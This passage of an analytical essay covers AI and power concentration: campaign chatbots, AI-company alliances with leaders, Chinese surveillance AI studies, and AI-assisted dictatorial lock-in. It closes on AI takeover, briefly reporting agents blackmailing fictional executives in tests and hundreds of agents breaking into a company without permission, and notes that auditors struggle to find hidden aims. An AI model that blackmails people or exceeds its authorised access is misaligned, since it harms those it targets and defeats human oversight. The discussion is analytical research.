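Real campaigns also struggle to get people to talk. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million voters. Just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Even if every reply had led to a conversation as effective as the open one on basic income, about 2,100 people would have changed sides, or 0.2%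 of those texted. Taylor won easily, so the bot almost certainly didn't decide the race.

Vendors sound more enthusiastic. One told Javaid (2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*) that some voters talk to its bot for hours, but its own figures, 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million messages, again come to about 1%. The bots also record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use this to shape later messages. That information might be worth more than the conversations, but nobody has published a measurement of its effect on votes.

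Even a small effect on voters can matter if an election is close or if a few more seats would give a party much more power. In Hungary's 2014 election, Fidesz won the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution by a single seat. AI persuasion that changed one vote in a hundred probably couldn't save an unpopular government, but it might give a popular one that majority.

### If the leader has an AI company as an ally

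So far the opposition has been able to use AI too. In the United States, the American Association of Political Consultants found that 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones used it daily, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025), on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, suggests that AI campaign tools will help challengers in safe seats most.

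An alliance between a head of government and a leading AI company could end this rough balance. The leader could offer contracts, permits for power stations and protection from competition law. In return, the company could share unreleased models with the leader, refuse to sell them to the opposition and adjust what its public chatbot tells voters.

A government and an AI company can normally restrain each other, but if they work together, neither has a reason to. The remaining obstacles are rival companies, the courts, and employees who might object or leak.

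The company might gain more from such an alliance than the leader. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign has equal access to the best AI, the company that supplies it can decide which positions it will argue for. Hadshar describes a future in which elections still take place, but biased AI systems run by technology companies help small groups within the parties choose the candidates, so that every serious candidate suits the companies.

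There is no documented case of a head of government and an AI company steering a chatbot to escape democratic checks. Clumsy attempts to steer a chatbot are easy to spot. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. A subtler attempt would have few opportunities to influence voters, because they rarely ask chatbots about elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

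Hungary's pro-government media foundation is probably the closest real comparison. Friendly business owners helped Orbán dominate what people read, and his government exempted the arrangement from the usual rules. He lost anyway, which shows the limits of this kind of control. But an AI company could offer a leader more than newspapers can, particularly if its systems also did the government's work.

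### Courts, federalism and the missing comparison

A US president couldn't copy Orbán directly, because amending the constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and the states run elections. A president who wanted to remove checks would have to rely much more on the executive branch, through appointments, investigations and orders that test the law. Obedient AI officials would be most useful there, and federalism gives less protection against this route than against the one Hungary took.

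Fisher thinks legislatures and courts could use AI to expand their own oversight, while people stay in charge. An AI model that could search 20,000 tax audits for political bias would be a real check, but the executive holds the records it would need. Equal access to AI is a good answer to worries about persuasion, but a much weaker one to worries about enforcement. An opposition party with the same AI as the government can answer its propaganda, but it can't audit the government's donors or give orders to the police.

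In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon doubts that AI will significantly shape election results soon and worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions. That loss could help a leader who wants to ignore a court, and it wouldn't show up in experiments that measure people's opinions before and after a chat with an AI.

Hungary's example also makes AI's contribution hard to measure. Orbán packed a court and rewrote the electoral law without AI, so if a leader in 2030 did the same using AI throughout, nobody could be very confident that AI had mattered. A clearer sign would be a government using AI to do something that human officials had previously prevented. For example, it might dismiss thousands of officials who had refused an unlawful order, then use AI to carry out the order and keep public services running. No elected government is known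 to have done that.

### Grades for the premises

| Premise | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An elected leader can remove checks step by step | Observed | Fidesz did so in Hungary after 2010, without AI |
| AI replaces officials who would refuse or leak | Assumed | Officials use AI as a tool, but people still give and carry out the important orders |
| AI makes selective enforcement cheap | Observed for choosing targets, inferred for large-scale use | The State Department used AI to screen students, but also had names from other sources |
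| AI finds loopholes faster than courts can close them | Inferred | Courts were too slow in Hungary, but they could use AI as well |
| AI persuades people | Demonstrated | Conversations change opinions and raise petition signing, though effects on opinion fade |
| AI persuasion wins elections | Assumed | Few voters reply to campaign bots, and stealth persuasion had very little effect |
| A leader and an AI company join forces against democratic checks | Inferred | Both could gain, and friendly owners helped Orbán control the media |
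| Courts and opponents fail to adapt in time | Inferred | Hungary's opposition needed 16 years to win, but it did win |

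## Does AI already strengthen autocracies?

Autocratic governments have bought AI for their police for more than a decade, and field data suggest that facial recognition helps Chinese police limit local unrest. There is much less evidence that AI has kept any regime in power, or that an autocracy could use it to dominate other countries.

### Police cameras and protest weather

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined several sets of Chinese records. They took 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news articles. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

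Police bought more of this technology after unrest in their prefecture (roughly, a city and its surroundings). When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. But prefectures with more unrest might have been buying more anyway, for instance because they were growing faster.

The researchers therefore used 18 weather measures, such as rain and thunder, to predict whether unrest would reach a given prefecture on days when it was also happening elsewhere in China. Purchases rose after this weather-driven unrest too, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. This is fairly good evidence that unrest causes police to buy AI.

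Measuring whether the AI then reduces unrest is harder, because police buy most where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protests. Beraja and his co-authors therefore looked at weather that usually brings people out, and tested whether it had less effect where police already owned more of the technology. One standard deviation more facial recognition cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. If good protest weather normally led to eight extra incidents, it would lead to about six with the added technology. A similar increase in facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

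Police choose whether to buy facial recognition, whereas the weather is outside their control, so the purchases may coincide with other measures that reduce unrest. A determined police chief might also arrest more people, for example, and the arrests might be what kept others at home. The researchers tested some alternative explanations. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, and local leaders' chances of promotion didn't explain the result either. These tests make a causal effect more likely, but they can't rule out every difference between prefectures. The estimate is also imprecise, and in its simplest version it is significant only at the 10% level.

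Another worry is that the study uses news reports to count unrest. If police with better technology also kept more incidents out of the news, protests would seem to fall even if only the coverage had fallen. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the study's counts are very similar to those from Radio Free Asia.

Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new officers had desk jobs. This is probably the best field evidence that AI can replace some of the people who enforce a ruler's orders. But officers still had to make the arrests, and any of them could refuse.

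The study's other main finding is that companies winning a first security contract after a period of unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The companies were also three times as likely to start exporting. One likely reason is that police work gave them access to large amounts of video and other government data.

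The researchers call the resulting cycle, in which repression helps the AI industry and the industry's products help repression, "AI-tocracy". They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main reason for its success in AI. Reducing local protests is also very different from preventing a coup, since close supporters topple most dictators and already have access to the ruler.

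### Who buys surveillance, and when

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, found mostly by searching company websites and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was second with 215.

Compared with its exports of other advanced technology, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such bias.

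Autocracies and weak democracies were also about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Their imports hadn't risen before the unrest, and mature democracies didn't import more when unrest rose. Autocracies and weak democracies also imported more Chinese arms during unrest, so they seem to buy surveillance AI as part of a wider crackdown.

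One study found that autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later had less free and fair elections. It found a similar but less certain decline where such governments had bought the technology from the United States. The AI's own effect is difficult to isolate, because a government that has decided to harass the opposition will probably buy cameras as well. The researchers say that the imports and the decline in elections may both result from the same push for control.

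One of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported a lot of surveillance AI during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If the imports made no difference and chance alone decided which six countries democratised, at most one of the six would be a heavy importer about 11% of the time. The comparison is suggestive, but six cases are too few to show that surveillance AI prevents democracy. The data also omit any deals that companies kept secret.

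### From faces to messages

Police can use facial recognition to identify people who attended a protest. Language models can read what people write, which used to require many human readers. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of about 16 million people.

Suppose a government wants to read a billion messages a day. If each message takes a person five seconds, the government would need about 174,000 people working eight-hour shifts. If each message is 100 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a language model processes), a model charging ten cents per million tokens could read them all for about 10,000 dollars a day. At that price, cost would no longer protect anyone from having their messages read, although the model would make mistakes and people would have to follow up on whatever it flagged.

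There are signs that people in China are building such systems. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model meant to flag sensitive content, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. It wasn't clear who had built the system.

In a February 2025 threat report, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT while working on a tool to monitor social media for protests in Western countries about China. In an October report, it described a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted help with a proposal to track Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people by comparing travel bookings with police records.

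OpenAI could see what these users asked for, but usually not whether anyone built the tools or whether they worked. Its reports also leave out people who use other companies' models. A security agency that can run a good Chinese model on its own computers has little reason to show its plans to an American company.

Predictive policing, which uses data to pick out people as likely offenders, has done great harm in China without advanced AI. In Xinjiang, police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to flag people as suspicious. According to documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and criminally detained another 706.

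Human Rights Watch examined the system's mobile app and found fairly simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drove a car registered to someone else. The state didn't need accurate predictions because it was willing to detain huge numbers of innocent people. It still relied on officers to question suspects and guards to run the camps. Better AI might make such a system cheaper or more selective, but the state would still need guards until machines could do their jobs.

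Governments can also control what AI tells the public. The US standards agency NIST tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Users may not notice when a chatbot's smooth answer leaves something out, whereas a blocked website is obvious. The tests didn't measure whether the censorship changes what Chinese users believe.

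### The dictator's information problem

Rulers who are feared have trouble learning how much support they really have, because frightened people don't tell them the truth. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in the 1990s. Officials also hide bad news. During China's Great Leap Forward, they reported grain harvests that didn't exist, and the state took grain based on those reports while people starved.

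Another economist, Timur Kuran, used the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real views under social pressure. He thought it helped to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Suppose ten people all dislike the government. The first will protest alone. The second and third will each join once two others are protesting, the fourth once three are, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. At first, only one person protests. But if the second becomes slightly braver and needs only one other protester, two people protest, the third joins them, and soon all ten are in the street, even though their opinions of the government have hardly changed.

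Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI could make autocrats' information problem worse. Machine learning appeals to rulers because it seems to reveal what people think without the risks of open debate or elections. But in an autocracy, much of the data it learns from is censored or comes from people who are afraid to speak freely. If it is dangerous to criticise a governor, a model trained on public posts will make the governor look popular. The ruler may not notice the bias, and would find it hard to correct even if they did.

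One reply is that AI doesn't have to rely on what people say in public. It could look at their private messages and searches, whether they move savings abroad, or what they tell a chatbot, all of which might reveal more than they would tell a pollster. This seems right, but this kind of monitoring works best when people don't know they are being watched. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, though most of those readers were in no danger of arrest.

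Rulers therefore face a trade-off between deterring protest and learning what people think. When everyone knows about the surveillance, fewer people protest, but they also learn to hide their views. Secret surveillance collects more honest information but deters nobody, and a government that began arresting people for their private chats would quickly lose that secrecy. Even a government with perfect access to those chats might not be able to predict a revolution. In the example of the ten protesters, the police would know that all ten disliked the government. They would also need to know how many others had to be protesting before the second person would join, which that person might not know.

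AI should be better at catching officials who lie about physical facts. Satellite images can show how much grain is growing, and electricity use can show whether a factory is running. With such checks, a ruler who wanted to know could have discovered much sooner that the harvest reports of the Great Leap Forward were false.

Rulers often choose not to have good advisers. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but makes losing power more dangerous for him. He then chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes bad decisions more likely. An AI adviser might be both loyal and competent, and it would have no career to protect. But the people who trained it would have careers to protect, and they might train it to flatter the ruler if they feared punishment for its unwelcome answers.

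Censorship doesn't necessarily remove accurate information from a model. Kimi K2 Thinking answers more openly in English, which suggests that at least some of its censorship restricts its answers rather than what it learned in training. A ruler could use an uncensored version privately. That would help with questions about history or foreign policy, but it might not help with questions about what the ruler's own subjects think, because honest data on that may not exist.

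The Chinese unrest study is some evidence against the strongest version of the argument in *Spirals of Delusion*, since police AI seems to work despite heavy censorship. But facial recognition doesn't depend on people saying what they really think. Successful policing may even make the information problem worse, because local protests can alert the central government to corrupt or incompetent officials. If facial recognition prevents those protests, Beijing may learn about these officials later.

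### If an autocracy took the lead

An autocracy with excellent surveillance mainly endangers its own people, unless it also gets ahead of other countries in AI. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) lists an autocracy overtaking the democracies as one of the two most likely ways for a very small group to gain control of the future. China is the only autocracy close enough to the AI frontier for this to be a realistic concern now.

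The size of China's gap with the United States depends on the test. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the Chinese model was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was no longer Anthropic's flagship model, in a text ranking by the testing platform Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this result was a sign the gap might have collapsed far faster than expected.

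The gap was much wider in hacking, which would matter more in a conflict. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), American and British government testers found Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the newest frontier models. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

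The latest comparison, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), reported on 4 December that Moonshot's newer model had matched the level of one American model within 93 days. It was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on a separate index. These comparisons leave out the stronger models that American companies have but haven't released.

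An eight-month lead for a country, like one for a company, would give a larger advantage if progress sped up. The advantage would be about 2.2-fold at METR's seven-month doubling time, but 256-fold if capability doubled every month. For now, faster progress would therefore favour the United States.

America's lead in computing power is probably larger than its lead in models. In May 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in Epoch's database of large AI clusters, and China about 15%. The database covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, so these shares are rough. Computing power would matter more if AI took over AI research.

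The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than those previously allowed, to approved Chinese customers. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so more imported chips or better domestic ones could let it catch up quickly in AI.

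The AI-tocracy cycle gives China a limited advantage. Police contracts helped facial-recognition companies write more software, but Beraja and colleagues describe most of the new products as small inventions. Video from street cameras is useful for recognising faces but probably much less useful for building an AI that can do research or design weapons.

Even an autocracy with a clear lead in AI would have to turn that lead into power over countries with nuclear weapons. It might try to find their submarines, disable their command systems or build effective missile defences. A failed attempt at any of these could start a nuclear war. Economic pressure would be safer, since countries that depended on its AI might concede without fighting, but they would also have time to look for other suppliers.

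The Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights so that anyone could run the model. The Chinese state does not get exclusive access to the country's best models when companies publish them, though the companies could stop publishing once their models became valuable enough to the state.

An autocracy could also come to lead in AI if the leading country stopped being a democracy. Forethought suggests that the best strategy for someone who wanted to rule the world might be to first seize power in the country with the best AI, probably the United States. Keeping democracies ahead of China protects against one route to world domination, but only while the leading country remains a democracy.

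### Grades for the premises

| Premise | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracies buy AI to control unrest | Observed | Chinese police buy more facial recognition after unrest, and other autocracies import more |
| The AI reduces unrest | Observed in China, though part of the causal claim is inferred | Protest weather has less effect where police own more of it, but police chose where to buy it |
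| AI keeps autocrats in power | Inferred | Few heavy importers became democracies, but the sample is small and other repression rose too |
| AI replaces the people who enforce a ruler's orders | Observed for some police hiring, assumed for most enforcers | Chinese police hired fewer officers after buying AI, but people still make arrests and guard prisoners |
| AI tells rulers what people really think | Inferred | Private data could reveal more than polls, but people hide their views when they know they are watched |
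| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | Inferred | Chinese models are months behind, with a wider gap in hacking and computing power |
| The leading autocracy dominates other countries | Assumed | It would have to overcome nuclear deterrence or make other countries dependent on its AI |

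## Could an AI-backed dictatorship last indefinitely?

Lock-in is a political order so stable that it could last for centuries or longer. The best-known totalitarian regimes were much shorter-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years, and the Soviet Communist Party fell from power in 1991 after about 74 years. In essay extracts published by Econlib (2005), Bryan Caplan asked whether such regimes were bound to be short-lived or had just been unlucky. If they were unlucky, a later regime could learn from their mistakes, and AI might help it avoid them.

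No regime has tested this. For now, the case for lock-in is a list of things that have ended dictatorships, with an explanation of how AI could prevent each one.

### How dictatorships have ended

Dictatorships end when the ruler dies, allies betray the ruler, the public revolts, a foreign army wins, the economy fails or a successor changes course. These causes often combine. For example, a recession may bring crowds into the streets, and the generals may then refuse to fire on them.

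In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied how non-monarch autocrats with at least 20 years in power left office after the Cold War. They found that 31% died in office, 24% fell to revolts and 10% to coups. The rest left in other ways, including civil war and foreign invasion. Coups account for about a third of exits among all autocrats, according to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*. Rulers who last 20 years have usually already got rid of anyone able to oust them.

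A ruler's death rarely brings down the regime. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases the regime was still in power a year later, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. Senior officials want to keep their privileges, so they have good reason to agree quickly on a successor. Frantz told Meduza (2023) that even among regimes built around one person, about 80% survive that person's death.

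This seems to contradict Caplan, who thought succession was the key to a totalitarian regime's longevity. But he was interested in how harshly a regime rules as well as whether it survives. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao, although the same parties stayed in power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially one who had ruled for decades. So Caplan was probably right that a dictator's death limits tyranny, mainly because successors rule less harshly.

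Regimes are also more likely to break down when a country is poor or its economy is growing slowly or shrinking. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) found this in data on more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds. In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Treisman argues that deliberate choices by rulers explain at most about a third of the transitions to democracy since 1800, and that in most of the others, rulers who were trying to keep power made mistakes that weakened them.

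### Keeping a ruler's aims after the ruler is gone

A dictatorship could avoid the problem of succession by keeping its ruler alive. Caplan once estimated an 80% chance that Stalin would still rule Russia if he had never aged. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagreed. He told 80,000 Hours that in his statistical model, leaders who didn't age would stay in power only about four years longer than the average of roughly 12, because the people around them would still overthrow them.

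In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a way to preserve a ruler's aims after the ruler dies. The regime would first build an AI system that understood those aims in detail and had the goal of carrying them out. Because the system is digital, the regime could store exact copies in many places, compare them regularly and replace any that had changed.

Such checks can make random damage extremely unlikely to matter. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted between checks, the chance that at least two are corrupted, enough to outvote a good one, is about 0.03%. With nine copies, the chance that at least five are corrupted is about one in 80 million.

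The harder problem is how to apply old instructions to new situations. The US Constitution has guaranteed "equal protection of the laws" since 1868, but in 1896 the Supreme Court read the phrase as allowing racial segregation, and in 1954 as forbidding it in public schools. Human institutions can preserve a text perfectly while its meaning changes. A regime with AI could also keep the same interpreter, by starting a fresh copy of the original system whenever a hard case arose. The systems that did the daily work might learn and change, but the original could test them and reset any that had drifted.

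In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse similarly imagine a regime that takes a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with new copies. No ruler has been able to do this with human officials. A loyal general grows old, has children to think about and eventually needs a replacement, who may be less loyal.

### The other causes

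Automated enforcement is supposed to prevent both betrayal and revolt. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that when long-serving autocrats died in office, the people around them had generally agreed on using repression. In 2005, for example, the security forces of Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, violently put down protests in Andijan, and he ruled until his death in 2016. Rulers who fell had usually lost the support of senior allies first. An army and police force of obedient machines would not split into hardliners and reformers, so the ruler could count on the kind of support Karimov had. AI surveillance, which already seems to help Chinese police limit local unrest, could also find organisers before they gathered a crowd.

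Machines could protect the ruler from some economic failures as well. A strike would matter little if AI and robots did most of the work, and a ruler with few human supporters would have fewer people to pay during a recession. But machines need electricity, chips and raw materials, so a shortage of any of these could still weaken the regime. If the regime also relied on AI for policing and defence, the same shortage could leave it with too few enforcers.

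A successor might want to change course, as Deng Xiaoping did after Mao. But if the machines running the army and civil service still followed the founder's stored aims, they might not carry out the successor's orders.

AI protects a dictatorship least against foreign defeat, because foreign governments can use AI too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's strongest claim is that an institution could pursue its aims for millions of years or more if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

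### What a small yearly risk adds up to

If a regime has the same chance p of collapsing every year, it lasts 1/p years on average, and its chance of lasting n years is

(1 − p)^n.

A regime with a constant 5% risk of falling each year would last 20 years on average and have about a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. At a 0.1% yearly risk, it would last 1,000 years on average and have a 37% chance of reaching 1,000 years. It would need a yearly risk of one in a million to have the same 37% chance of lasting a million years.

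The 5% figure is an illustration, but it is not far from historical rates. Djuve and colleagues found that between 1% and 5% of regimes broke down each year in the fairly stable decades between 1880 and the First World War. They count democracies and colonies as well as dictatorships, and treat some rule changes under the same leader as the end of a regime, so their rates are higher than a narrower definition would give.

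Small risks from separate causes roughly add up, so a single remaining cause can limit how far the total risk falls. Suppose the 5% breaks down as follows, and AI removes every cause except defeat abroad.

| Cause | Yearly risk without AI | Yearly risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Betrayal by allies | 1.5% | 0 |
| Revolt | 1% | 0 |
| Economic failure | 1% | 0 |
| Ruler's death | 0.5% | 0 |
| Successor who changes course | 0.5% | 0 |
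| Defeat abroad | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Total | 5% | 0.5% |

The regime now lasts 200 years on average, ten times as long as before, but it has only a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Better surveillance can't raise that chance, since the risk of revolt is already zero. The regime still has a 61% chance of lasting a century, which is longer than almost anyone living under it could hope to survive, so a dictatorship can be a catastrophe without lasting anywhere near indefinitely.

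The risk of breakdown also varies from year to year. About 20% of regimes broke down in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe. If a regime with a 0.1% annual risk of breakdown in normal years also faced one year like 1848 every century, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would fall from 37% to about 4%. A regime that wanted to last would therefore have to prepare for rare disasters, which are the hardest to foresee or practise for.

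Uncertainty about the yearly risk of collapse, however, makes very long survival more likely. If there is a 90% chance that an AI-backed regime has a 5% yearly risk, and a 10% chance that it has found a way to reduce this to 0.01%, it has about a 9% chance of lasting 1,000 years, almost all of it from the second possibility. We can learn little about that possibility from past dictatorships because none of them had such technology, and Sandberg's four-year average could hold even if a few rulers would stay for centuries. This is a good reason to take lock-in seriously even if most attempts at it would fail, though nobody knows whether 10% is anywhere near the right figure.

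### A world with rivals

Caplan thought totalitarian regimes faced a dilemma as long as freer countries existed. They need successors who believe in the system to keep it going. But they also have to let capable people learn from abroad to keep up with their rivals, and those people may then lose faith in the system.

A ruler who freezes institutions to preserve them might easily lose one percentage point of annual growth. If a rival's economy grows that much faster, its size relative to the ruler's will increase by a factor of about 2.7 in a century and about 20 in three centuries.

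Nuclear weapons weaken this argument, since a country can deter an invasion by a much richer one. AI weakens it too, because a regime could have machines do its research instead of sending scientists to study abroad, where they might come to doubt the regime. But a rival hundreds of times richer might eventually find a defence against nuclear missiles, or a way to disable the regime's AI.

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and raised it to 25% if it fell to one. These are personal guesses, but the 250-fold difference between the last two shows he thought independent rivals were the main protection.

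MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest two ways the world could lose those rivals. One country could outgrow all the others during an intelligence explosion, or the major powers could agree to a strong global government to manage dangerous technology. The second might be a reasonable response to real dangers. But Caplan warned, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), that people who want a world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could be creating a worse risk.

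### When every copy has the same flaw

Everything so far assumes that the AI systems are aligned with the ruler and stay that way. If they are not, they may turn on the ruler, which would result in an AI takeover. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people largely through fear, but they can't threaten an AI agent or force it to confess, and agents can cross borders. The states would also have to deal with many citizens who had lost their jobs to AI.

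That argument holds up well for a government that lets in large numbers of AI agents it doesn't control, but less well for one whose own AI systems are reliably loyal, because those systems could hunt down the uncontrolled agents. The outcome depends on whether rulers can solve alignment, which nobody has yet done for AI capable of running a state.

Even loyal AI systems can fail together if they are copies of one model. Comparing the copies reveals damage to one of them, but not a mistake in the original, because every copy contains it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. A state whose police, army and power stations ran on copies of one model could break down just as suddenly.

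The regime could use several AI systems with different designs, so that they were unlikely to share a flaw. But they may also disagree about what the founder wanted. A person or another system would then have to settle the dispute, and whoever controlled that decision could change the regime's course.

Updates create a similar problem. A regime that never updates its AI will eventually face attacks that its designers didn't anticipate, but updating it risks altering the aims it was meant to preserve. The stored original AI that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would help, since it could examine each new version before the regime used it. But it would have to understand systems that might be much more capable than itself, and current auditors already struggle to find hidden aims in models they can question freely.

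### Changes of mind and quarrels between heirs

Lock-in also requires someone who wants it. Many dictators seem mostly to want wealth, safety and power for as long as they live, and they have little to gain from controlling the distant future. Those who do care about it have to say what they want to preserve. "Keep my family in charge" becomes ambiguous if the family splits, and "protect the revolution" could justify almost any policy.

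A ruler may also change their mind. If the AI obeys the ruler's current orders, the ruler can reverse at 70 what they ordered at 50. If it keeps following the earlier orders instead, the ruler has given up power to a machine they can no longer redirect. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI might let people make commitments that last indefinitely, even if everyone involved comes to regret them. Most rulers would probably hesitate to bind themselves in this way.

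A cautious ruler would probably keep the power to change the system and pass that power to an heir. But then the system lasts only as long as whoever holds that power chooses to keep it. If there is a 1% chance each year that the person in charge makes a fundamental change, the original order lasts about 100 years on average, however well the machines preserve everything else.

Choosing an heir is itself dangerous. In 2019 Nursultan Nazarbayev, who had ruled Kazakhstan for 29 years, handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev but kept control of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him off the council and had Nazarbayev's former intelligence chief arrested. In Egypt, Hosni Mubarak's plan for his son to succeed him helped turn the elite against him before the revolution of 2011.

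AI could make it easier for rulers to name a successor safely. If Nazarbayev had commanded machines that obeyed only him until he died, Tokayev could not have used them against him. But an heir would still have a strong reason to want the ruler dead sooner, and the machines would need a reliable way to tell a natural death from a murder. If the ruler divided control among several heirs to keep any one of them from becoming too strong, each might end up with part of an automated army and use it against the others.

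### The nearest comparisons

The historical evidence for lasting dictatorship comes from regimes run by people. North Korea is probably the best example. The Kim family has ruled it since 1948, through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and has passed power from father to son twice. A regime with a 5% risk of falling each year would have only about a 2% chance of lasting that long. North Korea's real risk is probably lower, although among the many dictatorships since 1948, one or two would probably last this long by luck even at a 5% risk.

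North Korea shows that a very repressive regime can survive poverty and two successions without advanced AI, though it has also had nuclear weapons for about 20 years and Chinese support for much longer. The regime has lasted 78 years, which is a small fraction of 1,000 years.

People have little experience with using AI to preserve anyone's aims. Computers copy files exactly, and engineers have used error correction for decades. But AI companies replace their leading models within months or a few years, and no large language model has been in use for ten years, so nobody knows how an AI system would behave after running a police force for a century.

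Holden Karnofsky, a writer and grantmaker who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and could cite only informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* later defended the idea much more carefully. It argues fairly convincingly that AI could store aims and reproduce them accurately. It is much harder to be confident that a regime would avoid rivals, shared flaws and changes of mind for a thousand years, any one of which could end it.

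### Grades for the premises

| Premise | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A dictatorship can outlive its ruler | Observed | The regime usually survives when a dictator dies in office, though repression often eases later |
| AI can preserve a ruler's aims | Observed for exact copying of data, assumed for sound judgment over centuries | Error correction works, but no AI system has run a state |
| Automated enforcement prevents betrayal and revolt | Inferred | Rulers whose allies agree on repression tend to last, and obedient machines would not desert |
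| Machine labour protects the regime from economic failure | Inferred | Strikes would matter less, but shortages of power or chips could still weaken it |
| No rival defeats or outgrows the regime | Assumed | Independent countries still exist, and they can use AI too |
| The AI systems stay aligned and share no fatal flaw | Assumed | Comparing copies finds random damage but misses mistakes in the original |
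| The ruler wants permanence, can specify it and does not change course | Assumed | Many rulers want to stay in power for life, which is a much smaller ambition |
| Heirs do not fight or reform the system | Assumed | Chosen successors have turned on rulers, and no one has tried to bind heirs with AI |

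## Could AI systems take control for themselves?

An AI takeover would require machines that stop obeying people and are too capable for anyone to force them to obey, whereas a would-be dictator needs machines that obey. Nothing like an AI takeover has happened. But AI agents have blackmailed fictional executives in laboratory tests, and in July 2026 hundreds of agents worked together to break into a real company without permission. Researchers disagree about how much further such behaviour could go.

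### Six premises and their product

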